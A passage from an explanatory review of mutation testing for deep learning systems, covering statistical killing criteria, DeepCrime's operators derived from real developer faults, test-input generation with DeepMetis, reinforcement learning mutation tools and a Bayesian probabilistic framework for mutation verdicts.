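An operator's setting is useful if a strong test set kills the mutant and a weak one does not. Jahangirova and Tonella call a mutant likely equivalent if even the largest test set fails to kill it, and trivial if every test set kills it. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the lowest percentage at which the largest test set killed the mutant, and the second is the percentage at and above which every test set killed it. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the percentages in the first four rows refer to images of a single class (or a band of steering angles).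 Those in the last four refer to weights or neurons.

| Operator | MNIST-M1 | MNIST-M2 | CIFAR-M1 | CIFAR-M2 | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete images of one class | 75 to 90 | 50 to 95 | 75 to 80 | 75 to 85 | 50 to 80 |
| Delete images of any class | 25 to 99 | 10 to 95 | 5 to 75 | 50 to 90 | 25 to 90 |
| Assign random wrong labels | 50 to 75 | 25 to 75 | 25 to 50 | 25 to 75 | 25 to 50 |
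| Add noise to images | 75 to 85 | 25 to 90 | 25 to 75 | 25 to 80 | 25 to 75 |
| Weight shuffling | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Neuron effect blocking | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Neuron activation inverse | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Neuron switch | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |

Training data can be damaged a surprising amount before the model gets measurably worse. For MNIST-M1, three quarters of the 0s had to be removed. Trained weights are much more fragile, and only a narrow range of changes to them produces useful mutants. On both CIFAR models, shuffling the weights of 0.1% of neurons produced a useful mutant, but doing so for 0.5%, the next setting tried, produced a trivial one.

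Given these results, DeepMutation's fixed setting of 1% seems poorly chosen. For the data operators, it is below every setting that produced a kill. For weight shuffling, it would produce mutants that are too weak on both digit models and trivial on both photograph models. No single percentage works for all operators, or even for one operator on all models.

Three operators never produced a killed mutant at any setting: shuffling the training data, duplicating some of it, and changing biases. Jahangirova and Tonella suggest using them to check for other problems. If a change should not affect a model's performance, a developer can apply it and treat a fall in accuracy as a sign that something else is wrong.

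The remaining 17 operators all had at least one useful setting. For those that edit layers, the result depends on where the edit is made. Before training, the tool could remove a layer, add one or remove an activation function at 102 places across the five systems. The largest test set killed 40 of the resulting mutants, and 15 of those were trivial.

Jahangirova and Tonella also tried MutPy, a mutation tool for ordinary Python code, on the training programs. Of its 389 mutants, 176 crashed and 68 made no sense to evaluate, for example because they skipped the training. The largest test set killed 50 of the other 145. Nine of the 50 removed a layer, as one of DeepMutation's operators does, and ten changed how the program scales its data.

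They then compared their verdicts with thresholds of 1, 5 and 10 percentage points of lost accuracy. On CIFAR-M1, mislabelling 5% or 10% of one class pushed a few runs past the one-point threshold, although the groups of runs did not differ significantly. At 25%, the statistical criterion killed the mutant, but only 6 of the 25 runs lost more than a point, so a tester who trained the mutant once and used the one-point threshold would usually have missed it. The comparison shows that threshold verdicts vary from run to run, but it can't show that the statistical verdicts are correct, since there was nothing independent to check them against.

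The older rule failed on the steering task. It kills a mutant if the steering error on even one image exceeds a set limit, and it killed every mutant at all three limits tried.

### Weak and strong test sets

A good adequacy criterion should give a strong test set a higher score than a weak one. To check whether mutation score does this, Jahangirova and Tonella built two kinds of pairs of weak and strong test sets. The first kind paired a random 5% of the test data with a random 50%, which for MNIST-M1 meant 700 and 7,000 images.

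In the other, both sets were the same size (3,644 images each for MNIST-M1). The "easy" set held images that the original model classified correctly with high confidence, and the "difficult" set held images that it got wrong or was less sure of.

They computed mutation score, neuron coverage and two versions of surprise coverage for every set. The distance version uses the distances described in the opening section, which are measured between activation patterns. The likelihood version estimates how improbable an input's activations are, given those of the training data. In each pair in the table, the set that should be stronger comes second. The table omits the steering system because the surprise tool handled only classifiers.

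| Model and pair | Neuron coverage | Surprise, likelihood | Surprise, distance | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M1, 5% and 50% | 51, 53 | 27.10, 11.95 | 0.10, 0.11 | 54, 76 |
| MNIST-M1, easy and difficult | 53, 53 | 8.36, 24.85 | 0.10, 0.10 | 33, 70 |
| MNIST-M2, 5% and 50% | 42, 46 | 0.665, 1.09 | 0.10, 0.11 | 60, 80 |
| MNIST-M2, easy and difficult | 47, 42 | 0.6, 1.04 | 0.10, 0.10 | 50, 60 |
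| CIFAR-M1, 5% and 50% | 35, 35 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.20, 0.23 | 33, 50 |
| CIFAR-M1, easy and difficult | 35, 34 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.10, 0.10 | 40, 45 |
| CIFAR-M2, 5% and 50% | 41, 42 | 3.750, 5.19 | 0.20, 0.28 | 65, 57 |
| CIFAR-M2, easy and difficult | 43, 43 | 0.2, 0.21 | 0.1, 0.1 | 25, 48 |

Mutation score put seven of the eight pairs in the expected order, usually by a wide margin. The exception was CIFAR-M2, where the smaller set scored 65 and the larger one 57. This contradicts the paper's text, which says the larger set scored higher on every system. Likelihood surprise ordered five pairs as expected, distance surprise four and neuron coverage three. Neuron coverage barely changed even when the test set grew tenfold.

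Mutation score clearly did better, but the comparison favoured it. The difficult set consists of images on which the original model was unsure or wrong. Such images tend to lie near the decision boundary, so mutants were bound to do worse on them, whereas neuron coverage has no such link to confidence.

The size of the test set matters partly because it affects how precisely accuracy is measured. Each run has its own test split, so the choice of images adds noise to the accuracies. For a classifier that is right 99% of the time, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.38 percentage points with 700 images and 0.12 with 7,000. The larger set can therefore detect smaller drops in accuracy, even if its images are no more varied.

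A stronger test set here means one that is larger or more difficult for one model. Nobody checked whether the stronger sets found more real faults, and Jahangirova and Tonella left the relation between mutants and real faults to future work.

### What a kill by average accuracy means

In ordinary mutation testing, a single failing test kills a mutant, and the developer can identify that test. The statistical criterion applies to the test set as a whole, so there may be no particular image that killed the mutant.

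Comparing accuracy across runs can miss a mutant that fails on the same images every time, such as the crossed sevens from the opening section. Suppose a fixed test set of 10,000 digits contains ten crossed sevens, and the mutant misreads all ten in every run while the original always reads them correctly. The two are otherwise equally accurate, and the accuracy of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The mutant loses 0.1 points on average, so $d$ is 0.5, and with 20 runs $t$ is about 1.6, which is too low to kill the mutant. With 13 crossed sevens instead of ten, the test set would kill it.

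Enlarging the test set can also undo a kill. Adding images that every copy gets right makes no difference, because it shrinks the drop and the variation in proportion. But adding images that retrained copies get right or wrong almost at random increases the variation, so a mutant that was just past the cutoff may then survive. In ordinary mutation testing, extra tests never undo a kill. Gains can also cancel losses, so a mutant that classifies 7s worse and 1s better may have the same average accuracy as the original.

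Panichella and Liem describe the evaluation of a model as a single test case, which runs the model on all the test data and passes if accuracy reaches a limit such as 90%. On that reading, statistical killing still follows the classical pattern, because one test fails on the mutant. But the mutation score then measures how sensitive that one test is, and gives little information about which images make it sensitive. Jahangirova and Tonella concede that developers can tell from a surviving mutant in ordinary code which logic the tests missed, but cannot tell from a changed layer what pictures to add.

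Riccio and colleagues automated the search for those pictures. The standard test sets already had mutation scores of 100% for handwritten digits and 92.5% for a system that estimates where an eye is looking, so the researchers weakened both sets to leave room for improvement. For the digits, they removed every image on which the model was less than fully confident. They then targeted mutants that the training data killed but the weakened sets did not. Their tool repeatedly altered existing inputs, for example by bending the stroke of a digit, and kept the altered inputs that an original instance handled correctly and a mutant instance did not. It worked best when it checked each input against five instances of the mutant.

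The new inputs raised the sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. Riccio and colleagues also tested the enlarged sets on mutants that the search had not used, made by different operators, which they killed 82% of the time. This is good evidence that a tester can act on a low score, at least where a program can generate realistic inputs. The ordinary digit set's 100% score is more worrying, because a test set with no crossed sevens could presumably score 100% too.

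Other definitions track single inputs while still allowing for randomness. Humbatova and colleagues pair each original instance with a mutant instance and define an input's killing probability as the share of pairs in which the original is right and the mutant is wrong. If that happens in 14 of 20 pairs, the killing probability is 0.7, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.84. This figure should be compared with a baseline, because an image that the original gets right in 80% of trainings would have a killing probability of about 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) even against retrained copies of the unmutated model.

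Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, return to the idea that one test is enough to kill a mutant. They study object detectors for robots, and their mutants switch off neurons at random while the detector runs, so repeated runs on the same image can differ without any retraining. In one of their scores, a mutant counts as killed if, on at least one image, it misses objects or reports objects that the original did not significantly more often than chance would explain. This rule would catch the crossed sevens. But because it checks each image separately, with 10,000 images and a 5% significance level as many as 500 could appear significant by chance, so a tester would need a much stricter cutoff for each image.

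## DeepCrime's operators taken from real faults

Statistical killing can show that a mutant behaves differently from the original, but the mutant's fault may still be one that no developer would introduce. DeepCrime, which Humbatova and colleagues released in 2021, keeps the statistical criterion but uses mutation operators that imitate mistakes developers reported making when they built deep learning systems.

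### A catalogue of real faults

Most of the operators come from an earlier catalogue, *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova et al., 2019). It analysed 1,059 items about programs that use the deep learning libraries TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. Of these, 477 were Stack Overflow discussions and 582 were bug reports and code changes on GitHub. Only 149 of the items described a fault specific to deep learning. The rest included ordinary programming errors, bugs in the libraries and problems with no clear cause.

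The researchers also interviewed ten academics and ten practitioners, for 37 minutes on average, and noted 226 mentions of specific faults. Wrong training labels came up 12 times in the interviews but only once online, and a shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online. Arrays of the wrong shape were more common online, with 21 cases compared with five in the interviews. The two sources probably differ because people online can't help with a bad dataset the way they can with a crash.

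The taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five broad categories: model structure, training, the shape and format of inputs, the use of graphics processors, and calls to library functions. Another 21 developers then said which of 15 narrower categories they had encountered. Faults in the training data were the most common, encountered by 95% of the developers, and 78% of those who had encountered them said they took a lot of effort to find and fix. A missing, redundant or wrong layer was the least common, at 24%, although two of DeepMutation's eight source-level operators introduce this kind of fault.

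Only six of the taxonomy's 92 fault types had a counterpart among the operators of DeepMutation and MuNN, and all the matching operators change the data or the program before training. No fault in the taxonomy resembles a change to the weights of a trained model, which supports Panichella and Liem's complaint that operators of this kind are unrealistic. Other researchers have since adopted the taxonomy as a standard list. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses it to classify the faults in public collections, and Ahmed and colleagues use it in their direct comparison of mutants with real faults.

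### Turning faults into operators

Humbatova and colleagues derived 35 operators from three studies. Twenty-seven came from the taxonomy. Five came from *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, in which Islam and colleagues (2019) examined 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 bug fixes from GitHub. The last three came from Zhang and colleagues' 2018 study of 175 TensorFlow bugs.

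Two of the researchers went through the original reports, described each fault briefly and proposed an operator to imitate it. They considered 49 faults from the interviews, agreed at once on 42 and settled the rest by discussion. They left out any fault that always crashes the program, since every test set would kill the resulting mutant. DeepCrime therefore covers only faults that let training finish and may produce a worse model.

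The tool implements 24 of the operators, in eight groups:

- Training data (five operators). They give some examples wrong labels, delete a share of all examples, delete examples from classes that are already rare, add random noise, or make two classes overlap. To create an overlap, DeepCrime copies examples from the largest class and gives the copies the label of the second largest.
- Hyperparameters (four). These are settings that a developer chooses before training. The operators lower the learning rate, change the number of epochs (passes through the training data), change the batch size (how many examples the program processes before each update of the weights), or turn batching off.
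- Activation functions (three). The operators add, remove or replace the activation function of one layer.
- Regularisation (five). Regularisation discourages a model from memorising its examples. Three operators add, remove or change a penalty on the weights. Another changes the dropout rate, the share of neurons that the program switches off at random in each training step. The fifth changes how many epochs without improvement the program tolerates before it stops early.
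- Weights (three). One operator changes how the program chooses the starting weights, and two add or remove a layer's biases.
- Loss function (one). The operator replaces the formula that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, which training tries to minimise.
- Optimisation (two). One operator replaces the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights. The other changes the limit that keeps those changes from becoming too large.
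- Validation (one). The operator removes the validation set, which developers set aside to monitor training.

Ten of the 11 remaining operators would change layers, for example by deleting a layer or altering its number of neurons, and some of the mutants would crash.

A more surprising gap is preprocessing, such as scaling all pixel values to a standard range before training. A missing preprocessing step is the most frequent fault in the taxonomy, with 33 mentions, yet none of the 35 operators removes one. The right steps differ so much between applications that a general operator would be hard to write. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues tested debugging tools on both DeepCrime's mutants and real faults. They took most of their fault types from DeepCrime but had to add one for wrong preprocessing.

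### From a wrong label to a mutated model

DeepCrime's changed-labels operator creates mutants by mislabelling training data, a fault that interviewees described as common and annoying. People usually introduce wrong labels while labelling data by hand. The tester can set which label to corrupt and what percentage of its examples to change. If the tester names no label, DeepCrime picks the most frequent one in the training set. In MNIST that is the digit 1, with 6,742 images, so a setting of 50% relabels 3,371 of them.

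DeepCrime makes this change by editing the training program. It parses the Python code into a tree and finds the call to `fit`, the Keras function that runs the training. From that call it reads the names of the variables that hold the images and labels. It then inserts a call to a function that corrupts the labels and converts the tree back into ordinary Python. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

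```
x_train, y_train = load_images()
y_train = change_labels(y_train, label=1, percentage=50)  # inserted
model.fit(x_train, y_train, epochs=12)
```

Running the program 20 times produces 20 instances of the mutant. They have the same layers as the original, but their weights come from training on data with thousands of wrong labels. The mutant may misread 1s, or it may still read them correctly despite the noise, because half of the labels are right. To find out, the tester has to compare these instances with 20 instances of the original.

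The operator needs classes. When a system predicts a number instead, such as a steering angle, DeepCrime first sorts the values into three bands, with boundaries at one standard deviation below and above zero.

### Searching for a fault of the right size

Mislabelling two images will probably have no measurable effect, while mislabelling every image of a 1 will ruin the model's answers on 1s. DeepCrime looks for the mildest setting that a given set of data can still kill. It uses binary search when the setting is a percentage or lies in another range where the damage grows steadily.

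Suppose the operator deletes training data and the test set can kill any mutant that has lost at least 30%. DeepCrime first tries the most extreme setting, 99%, and then the midpoint, 49.5%. The test set kills both mutants. The next midpoint, 24.75%, survives, so the search moves up to 37.1% (killed), down to 30.9% (killed) and down again to 27.8% (survives). It stops there because the gap between 27.8% and 30.9% is smaller than the chosen precision of five percentage points. The search trained 120 mutated models across six settings, while trying settings five points apart would have taken about 400.

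Binary search never returns to a half of the range it has ruled out. If random variation in training makes the 49.5% mutant survive, the search tests only higher percentages, and the estimated boundary is about 20 points too high.

Optimisers and activation functions can't be ordered from mild to severe, so DeepCrime tries every option on a list. For the batch size, Humbatova and colleagues tried a quarter, half, double and four times the original value. If an operator also required choosing a layer to change, they picked one at random.

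### Killable, trivial and redundant mutants

DeepCrime uses the training set to decide whether a mutant can be killed, assuming that a model is most sensitive to its training data. An operator is killable if the training set kills it at one or more settings. If the training set cannot kill a mutant, DeepCrime treats the mutant as likely equivalent to the original model.

The mutation score follows from the same idea. Let $R$ be the training set, $T$ the test set and $K(o, X)$ the settings of operator $o$ that a set of data $X$ kills. The score for one operator is

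$$\text{MS}(o, T) = \frac{|K(o,T) \cap K(o,R)|}{|K(o,R)|},$$

and the overall score is the average over all operators. If the training set kills mutants that have lost between 5% and 99% of their data, and the test set kills only those that have lost between 25% and 99%, the score is 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. A score of 1 means that the test set is as sensitive as the training set.

The formula gives every percentage point of the range equal weight. In the example, the test set misses every fault between 5% and 25% and still scores 0.79, even though a team is surely more likely to lose a tenth of its data than nine tenths. DeepCrime takes its fault types from real cases, but the search determines the size of each fault.

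Removing regularisation may leave a model just as accurate on the training set but worse on new data. The training set would then fail to kill the mutant, so the mutation score would exclude that mutant even if the test set exposed it. None of the five systems in the experiments had a weight penalty that DeepCrime could remove, so the experiments do not show how often this happens.

To measure triviality, DeepCrime averages the killing probability over all training inputs. A mutant is trivial if this average is at least 0.9, meaning that an input exposes it, on average, in at least nine out of ten pairs of instances.

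To find redundant mutants, DeepCrime compares the killing probabilities of two mutants on each input. It counts an input only if the 90% confidence intervals for the two probabilities do not overlap. With 20 runs, an input that kills one mutant in 6 runs and the other in 14 is just barely counted. If the first mutant has the lower probability on nearly all the counted inputs, it subsumes the second, which is then redundant.

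This works well for two strengths of the same fault but is less convincing for unrelated faults, because it mostly ranks mutants by how hard they are to kill. A fault-free retrained copy of the original would have a low killing probability on almost every input, so it could subsume nearly any real mutant.

### Results on five systems

Humbatova and colleagues tested DeepCrime on five systems:

- The digit classifier uses MNIST and has an accuracy of 99.03%.
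- The speaker recogniser identifies which of five political leaders is speaking and is 98.29% accurate. It has 5,401 training and 1,350 test recordings.
- The film recommender predicts how users will rate films, from about 73,000 training ratings.
- The steering system predicts the steering angle of a simulated car from 9,792 training images.
- The gaze system estimates where a computer-generated eye is looking, with an average error of 3 degrees. It has 103,428 training and 25,857 test images.

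The last three systems predict numbers, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within one rating point of the true value for films, 0.3 for steering and 5 degrees for gaze.

Twenty of the 24 operators applied to at least one system. The researchers tried 670 settings and trained 20 models with each, producing 13,400 mutated models.

| System | Killable operators | Settings tried | Killable settings | Trivial | Redundant |
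|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 15 of 18 | 217 | 75 | 0 | 38 |
| Speakers | 10 of 16 | 119 | 56 | 0 | 28 |
| Films | 10 of 11 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 4 |
| Steering | 7 of 15 | 101 | 40 | 9 | 37 |
| Gaze | 14 of 17 | 157 | 66 | 4 | 6 |

Of the 670 settings, 280 (42%) were killable. Binary search tries settings on both sides of the boundary between killable and unkillable, so the share of killable operators is a better guide. It ranges from under half for steering to nearly all for films. In the detailed results, nine operators were killable on every system to which they applied, though the paper's text gives ten. Five of those nine applied to all five systems: changing labels, deleting data, changing the number of epochs, replacing the loss function and replacing the optimiser.

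Two operators never produced a killable mutant, one that removes the validation set and one that changes the dropout rate. The first result is unsurprising because validation data affects the weights only if the program uses it to make a decision, such as when to stop training.

Only 13 of the 280 mutants were trivial, and 12 of those came from replacing the loss function. On the speaker recogniser, that operator had an average triviality of 0.79, compared with 0.06 for changing labels. The difference makes sense because a wrong loss function can change the training goal entirely, while wrong labels spoil only some of the examples.

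Changing labels produced killable mutants over 97% of the operator's range on the digit classifier. The training set could detect the fault once about 3% of the 1s, or some 200 of the 60,000 images, had wrong labels. Part of the reason may be that the training set, unlike a test set, contains the mislabelled images, so a model that has memorised their wrong labels will fail on them.

On the digit and speaker systems, half of the killable mutants were redundant, often because they used extreme settings such as deleting 99% of the data. The steering system's figure of 37 redundant mutants out of 40 is misleading because one mutant, with 18.75% of one band's labels changed, was so hard to kill that it subsumed almost all the others. Without it, only seven mutants would be redundant.

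### Sensitivity to weaker test sets

Humbatova and colleagues then compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++. They used each system's ordinary test set as the strong one and removed the most revealing inputs to make a weak one. For the two classifiers, the weak set kept only the inputs that the original model classified with a confidence of exactly 1, which left 4,813 of the 10,000 digits and 686 of the 1,350 recordings. For steering and gaze, they removed inputs on which the original model's error was reliably small, because a mutant's extra error is easiest to notice on those inputs. They excluded the film recommender from the comparison because DeepMutation++ does not work on it.

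The researchers measured how far the weak set's score fell below the strong set's with

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|\text{MS}(\text{strong}) - \text{MS}(\text{weak})|}{\text{MS}(\text{strong})}.$$

| System | DeepMutation++: weak, strong | Sensitivity | DeepCrime: weak, strong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.051, 0.059 | 14% | 0.119, 1.000 | 88% |
| Speakers | 0.062, 0.085 | 27% | 0.468, 0.850 | 45% |
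| Steering | 0.191, 0.198 | 3% | 0.000, 0.770 | 100% |
| Gaze | 0.277, 0.334 | 17% | 0.622, 0.925 | 33% |

DeepCrime was more sensitive than DeepMutation++ on all four systems, but the different formulas behind the two tools' scores can alone produce a large gap in sensitivity. The DeepMutation++ scores are averages over single inputs, while DeepCrime's are based on yes-or-no verdicts about the whole test set.

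If a mutant changes the answer on 6% of the inputs in the strong set and 5% of those in the weak set, its average score falls from 0.06 to 0.05, a sensitivity of 17%. If the statistical test gives an effect size of 0.8 on the strong set and 0.6 on the weak one, only the strong set kills the mutant, because the cutoff for significance with 20 runs is about 0.64. For the same mutant and test sets, the verdict therefore goes from 1 to 0, a sensitivity of 100%.

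The comparison therefore shows that DeepCrime as a whole, including its operators, search and formula, responds more strongly than DeepMutation++ to this kind of weakening. It does not show that the real-fault operators are the reason. Humbatova and colleagues offer that as one explanation, and the other is that faults introduced before training can affect the whole model, while DeepMutation++ mostly alters a small random share of the weights. Separating these effects would require scoring both tools' mutants with one formula, which was feasible because Jahangirova and Tonella had already applied statistical killing to post-training mutants.

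The researchers also dropped operators whose results had too little statistical power before calculating DeepCrime's scores. This removed eight operators for the digit system, two for the speaker system, and four each for the steering and gaze systems. The remaining results are more reliable, but the digit test set's perfect score of 1 is based on only some of DeepCrime's operators.

Even a fair sensitivity figure would need careful interpretation because it is a ratio. A fall from 0.77 to 0 and a fall from 0.02 to 0 both count as 100%. The weak test sets are also extreme, since few testers would collect only the images that are easiest for their model.

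### Inputs that kill surviving mutants

DeepCrime also supplied the mutants that Riccio and colleagues targeted in their search for new test inputs. Their tool, DeepMetis, started from the same weak sets of 4,813 digits and 4,000 eye images.

The weak test sets left 109 mutants alive, 71 for digits and 38 for gaze. The training data could not kill 80 of them either, so the researchers set those aside as likely equivalent. That left 29, about a quarter of the survivors, as evidence of a gap in the tests. From these, the researchers kept one digit mutant per operator and all ten gaze mutants, for a total of 22 targets.

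Some of the digit targets had large faults. One was trained with 90% of its training data removed, and another was trained for one epoch instead of 12. The weak test set killed neither, presumably because even a badly trained classifier can classify the clearest digits correctly.

DeepMetis improves its inputs over many generations. It represents a digit as a set of curves and moves one control point at a time, so that the result still looks like handwriting. It then runs the new image through five instances of the mutant and adds up their scores. An instance that classifies the image correctly scores its confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit, and one that misclassifies it scores −1. If three instances score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and the other two misclassify the image, the total is −0.6. DeepMetis favours images with low totals and images that differ from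 those it has already saved.

| Test set | Digits: score on the targets | Images added | Gaze: score on the targets | Images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak set alone | 2% | 0 | 29% | 0 |
| With DeepMetis | 89% | 19 | 68% | 517 |
| With DLFuzz | 85% | 91 | not applicable | not applicable |
| With DeepJanus | 61% | 8 | 33% | 76 |

The figures for added images are averages per mutant. Adding 19 images to 4,813 can kill a mutant because the original model gets nearly everything in the weak set right every time it is trained. Its accuracy hardly varies, so a drop of a few tenths of a point is enough for a kill. The drop caused by the same images would be harder to detect in an ordinary test set, where accuracy varies more.

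DLFuzz and DeepJanus are two other input generators. DLFuzz alters pixels until a model gives a wrong answer, and Riccio and colleagues ran it on the mutants. DeepJanus looks for inputs near the point where the original model starts to fail, and does not use the mutants. On digits, its eight images still raised the score from 2% to 61%, but much of that improvement seems to come from adding any borderline images to a set that had none. On gaze, DeepJanus barely helped, so the mutants did give the search useful guidance.

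The success rate against mutants that the search had not used was 82% of runs overall, 90% on digits and 71% on gaze. Two of these mutants survived nine runs out of ten. One was a digit classifier that used a different method of choosing its starting weights and was almost equivalent to the original. The other was a gaze model trained with 46% of its data removed.

The evidence that a low mutation score can guide improvement is limited because these unseen faults also came from DeepCrime. Riccio and colleagues used them because they knew of no public collection of reproducible real deep learning faults. A person also has to check each new digit image, because moving a stroke can turn a 1 into a 7. The program that draws the eye images records the true direction of the gaze, so those images don't need this check.

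### Fault-based operators for reinforcement learning

DeepCrime works on models that learn from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. Without a fixed test set, a test is usually a starting situation, such as the position and speed of a cart that must keep a pole upright.

Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues built RLMutation, a tool with 11 operators drawn from fault taxonomies and earlier tools (*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, 2023). Some operators corrupt what the agent observes, for example by adding noise to its rewards. Others imitate programming mistakes, such as failing to record that an episode has ended, and others change the agent's neural network. The tool can also combine two faults, since a pair is sometimes harder to detect than either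 fault alone. Tambon and colleagues found that whether a mutant counts as killed can depend on the tester's definition of killing.

A second tool, *μPRL*, imitates the faults of developers who use ready-made reinforcement learning algorithms instead of writing their own. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 posts and GitHub items, sorted the faults into 48 types and derived 15 operators. They implemented eight, which change settings such as the length of training or the weight the agent gives to future rewards. The other seven need custom code for each environment or do not apply widely enough.

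They trained ten pairs of original and mutated agents for each mutant and compared the successes and failures within each pair. For example, if the original succeeds in 48 of 50 episodes and the mutant in 40, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the pair counts as killed. The score is the average share of killed pairs, excluding pairs in which the mutant did better than the original.

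Thomas and colleagues then compared an easy set of starting situations with a harder set chosen to make the agents fail. Sensitivity was 0.11 and 0.18 for two agents on the cart-and-pole task, but between 0.5 and 1 for six agents on harder tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or parking a car. The sensitivity of 1 came from a simulated humanoid robot, where the mutation score was 0 with the easy set and 0.17 with the harder one, so even the harder set missed most of the mutants.

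RLMutation's sensitivity never exceeded 0.04 on the tasks that both tools could handle. The researchers again used a different rule for each tool, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the easy situations already killed at least 83% of RLMutation's mutants, which left little room for harder situations to improve the score. At least part of the gap therefore probably comes from the mutants.

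## Probabilistic mutation testing and verdicts that change between samples

DeepCrime's statistical rule allows for randomness in training, but each verdict still rests on one set of 20 trained originals and 20 trained mutants. A second tester who trains a new set from the same code and data may get the opposite verdict. Tambon and colleagues measured how often this happens and proposed probabilistic mutation testing, which replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an estimate of how often the test would kill the mutant.

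### How often the verdict changes

The experiment used DeepCrime's digit classifier and its operator that deletes training data. Tambon and colleagues trained 200 instances of the original model and 200 mutants at each of five settings. For each setting, they drew 20 originals and 20 mutants at random, applied DeepCrime's test (a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5) and repeated the draw 100 times. As a check, they also split the originals into two halves and tested one against the other. They repeated the whole procedure for 50 different splits, always with the same test set.

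The table's last column gives the resulting kill rates. The middle columns give the result of the single test on the instances that Humbatova and colleagues published with DeepCrime, as listed in the new paper's code and data (*Replication package for "A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing"*).

| Training data deleted | p-value | Effect size | Single verdict | Kill rate over repeated draws |
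|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 6% |
| 3.1% | 0.907 | 0.04 | survives | 13% |
| 9.29% | 0.048 | 0.62 | killed | 45% |
| 12.38% | 0.387 | 0.27 | survives | 47% |
| 18.57% | 0.001 | 1.01 | killed | 85% |
| 30.93% | below 0.001 | 1.63 | killed | 100% |

Only the largest deletion gave the same verdict almost every time. Two testers who each trained their own copies would disagree about half the time at 9.29% deletion (2 × 0.45 × 0.55) and about a quarter of the time at 18.57%.

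The single verdicts are also out of order, since the mutant with 9.29% of its training data deleted was killed and the one with 12.38% deleted survived. The first was killed only narrowly. DeepCrime's linear model gave a p-value of 0.048, but an ordinary t-test with the same effect size gives about 0.056, so the mutant would survive. DeepCrime's binary search would look only at larger deletions after trying 12.38%, but only at smaller ones after trying 9.29%.

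For a mutant that is worse than the original, the kill rate is the statistical power of the test. With 20 runs each of the mutant and the original, a kill rate of 45% corresponds to a true effect size of about 0.58, slightly below the observed effect size of about 0.62 needed to kill the mutant in a single sample.

DeepCrime excluded mutations for which the test had a power below 0.8, as Tambon and colleagues note in their paper on reinforcement learning. The killing rule in this experiment omits that condition. The power calculated from the observed effect sizes is far below 0.8 at both 9.29% and 12.38%, so the condition would have removed the contradictory pair. But it would also have made the verdict on another mutant depend on the sample. With 20 runs, a power of 0.8 requires an observed effect size of about 0.89, and the mutant with 18.57% of its data deleted would reach that in only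 a little over half of all samples.

### From repeated tests to a probability

Probabilistic mutation testing works as follows:

1. Train a pool of original instances and a pool of mutant instances, 200 of each in the experiments.
2. Draw 20 instances from each pool and apply the killing test, which gives 1 for a kill and 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat step 2 $N$ times (100 in the experiments) and count the kills, $k$.
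4. Use the count to estimate the kill rate $\pi$, the probability that a new sample gives a kill.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on many resampled versions of the two pools and average the estimates.
6. Compare the average with what a certain kill and a certain survival would look like, and decide.

The kill rate applies to a whole test set, while the killing probability, which Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues use in place of a verdict, applies to a single input.

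Step 4 uses Bayesian estimation. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about $\pi$ before any test. Tambon and colleagues chose the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the samples are independent, the probability of $k$ kills is

$$P(k \mid \pi) = \binom{N}{k}\pi^k(1-\pi)^{N-k}.$$

Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling the result so that it integrates to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution of $\pi$ in the light of the count:

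$$p(\pi \mid k) = \frac{\pi^k(1-\pi)^{N-k}}{B(k+1,\,N-k+1)}.$$

The denominator, the beta function, is the rescaling constant. The posterior is a beta distribution, Beta($k+1$, $N-k+1$), with mean $(k+1)/(N+2)$. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains $\pi$ with 95% probability under the posterior.

If the test kills a mutant in 14 of 20 samples, the posterior is Beta(15, 7), with a mean of 15/22, or about 0.68, and a peak at 0.70. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. There is a 96% probability that the kill rate is above one half, but the data do not show whether it is nearer to 0.5 or to 0.85. With 70 kills in 100 samples, the interval would shrink to about 0.60 to 0.78. The prior has little influence. Using Beta(1/3, 1/3), another prior that Tambon and colleagues considered, moves the mean for 14 kills in 20 only from 0.68 to 0.69.

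### Samples from a shared pool

These intervals assume that every sample consists of newly trained instances. Twenty such samples would require 400 originals and 400 mutants. Two pools of 200 instances provide only ten non-overlapping samples, and seven kills in ten would give a much wider interval, from about 0.39 to 0.89.

Drawing more samples from the same pools takes little computation and makes the interval as narrow as the tester likes. But the interval narrows around the kill rate for those particular instances, which may differ from the kill rate for the training process. In the extreme case, a tester has only 20 originals and 20 mutants, so every draw of 20 contains the same instances and gives the same verdict. If that verdict is a kill, 20 draws produce 20 kills and a credible interval from 0.84 to almost 1, although the tester has effectively run one test.

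In the first experiment, the kill rate at 9.29% varied between the 50 splits with a standard deviation of 0.12. Randomly drawing 100 samples would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so most of the variation came from which instances were available.

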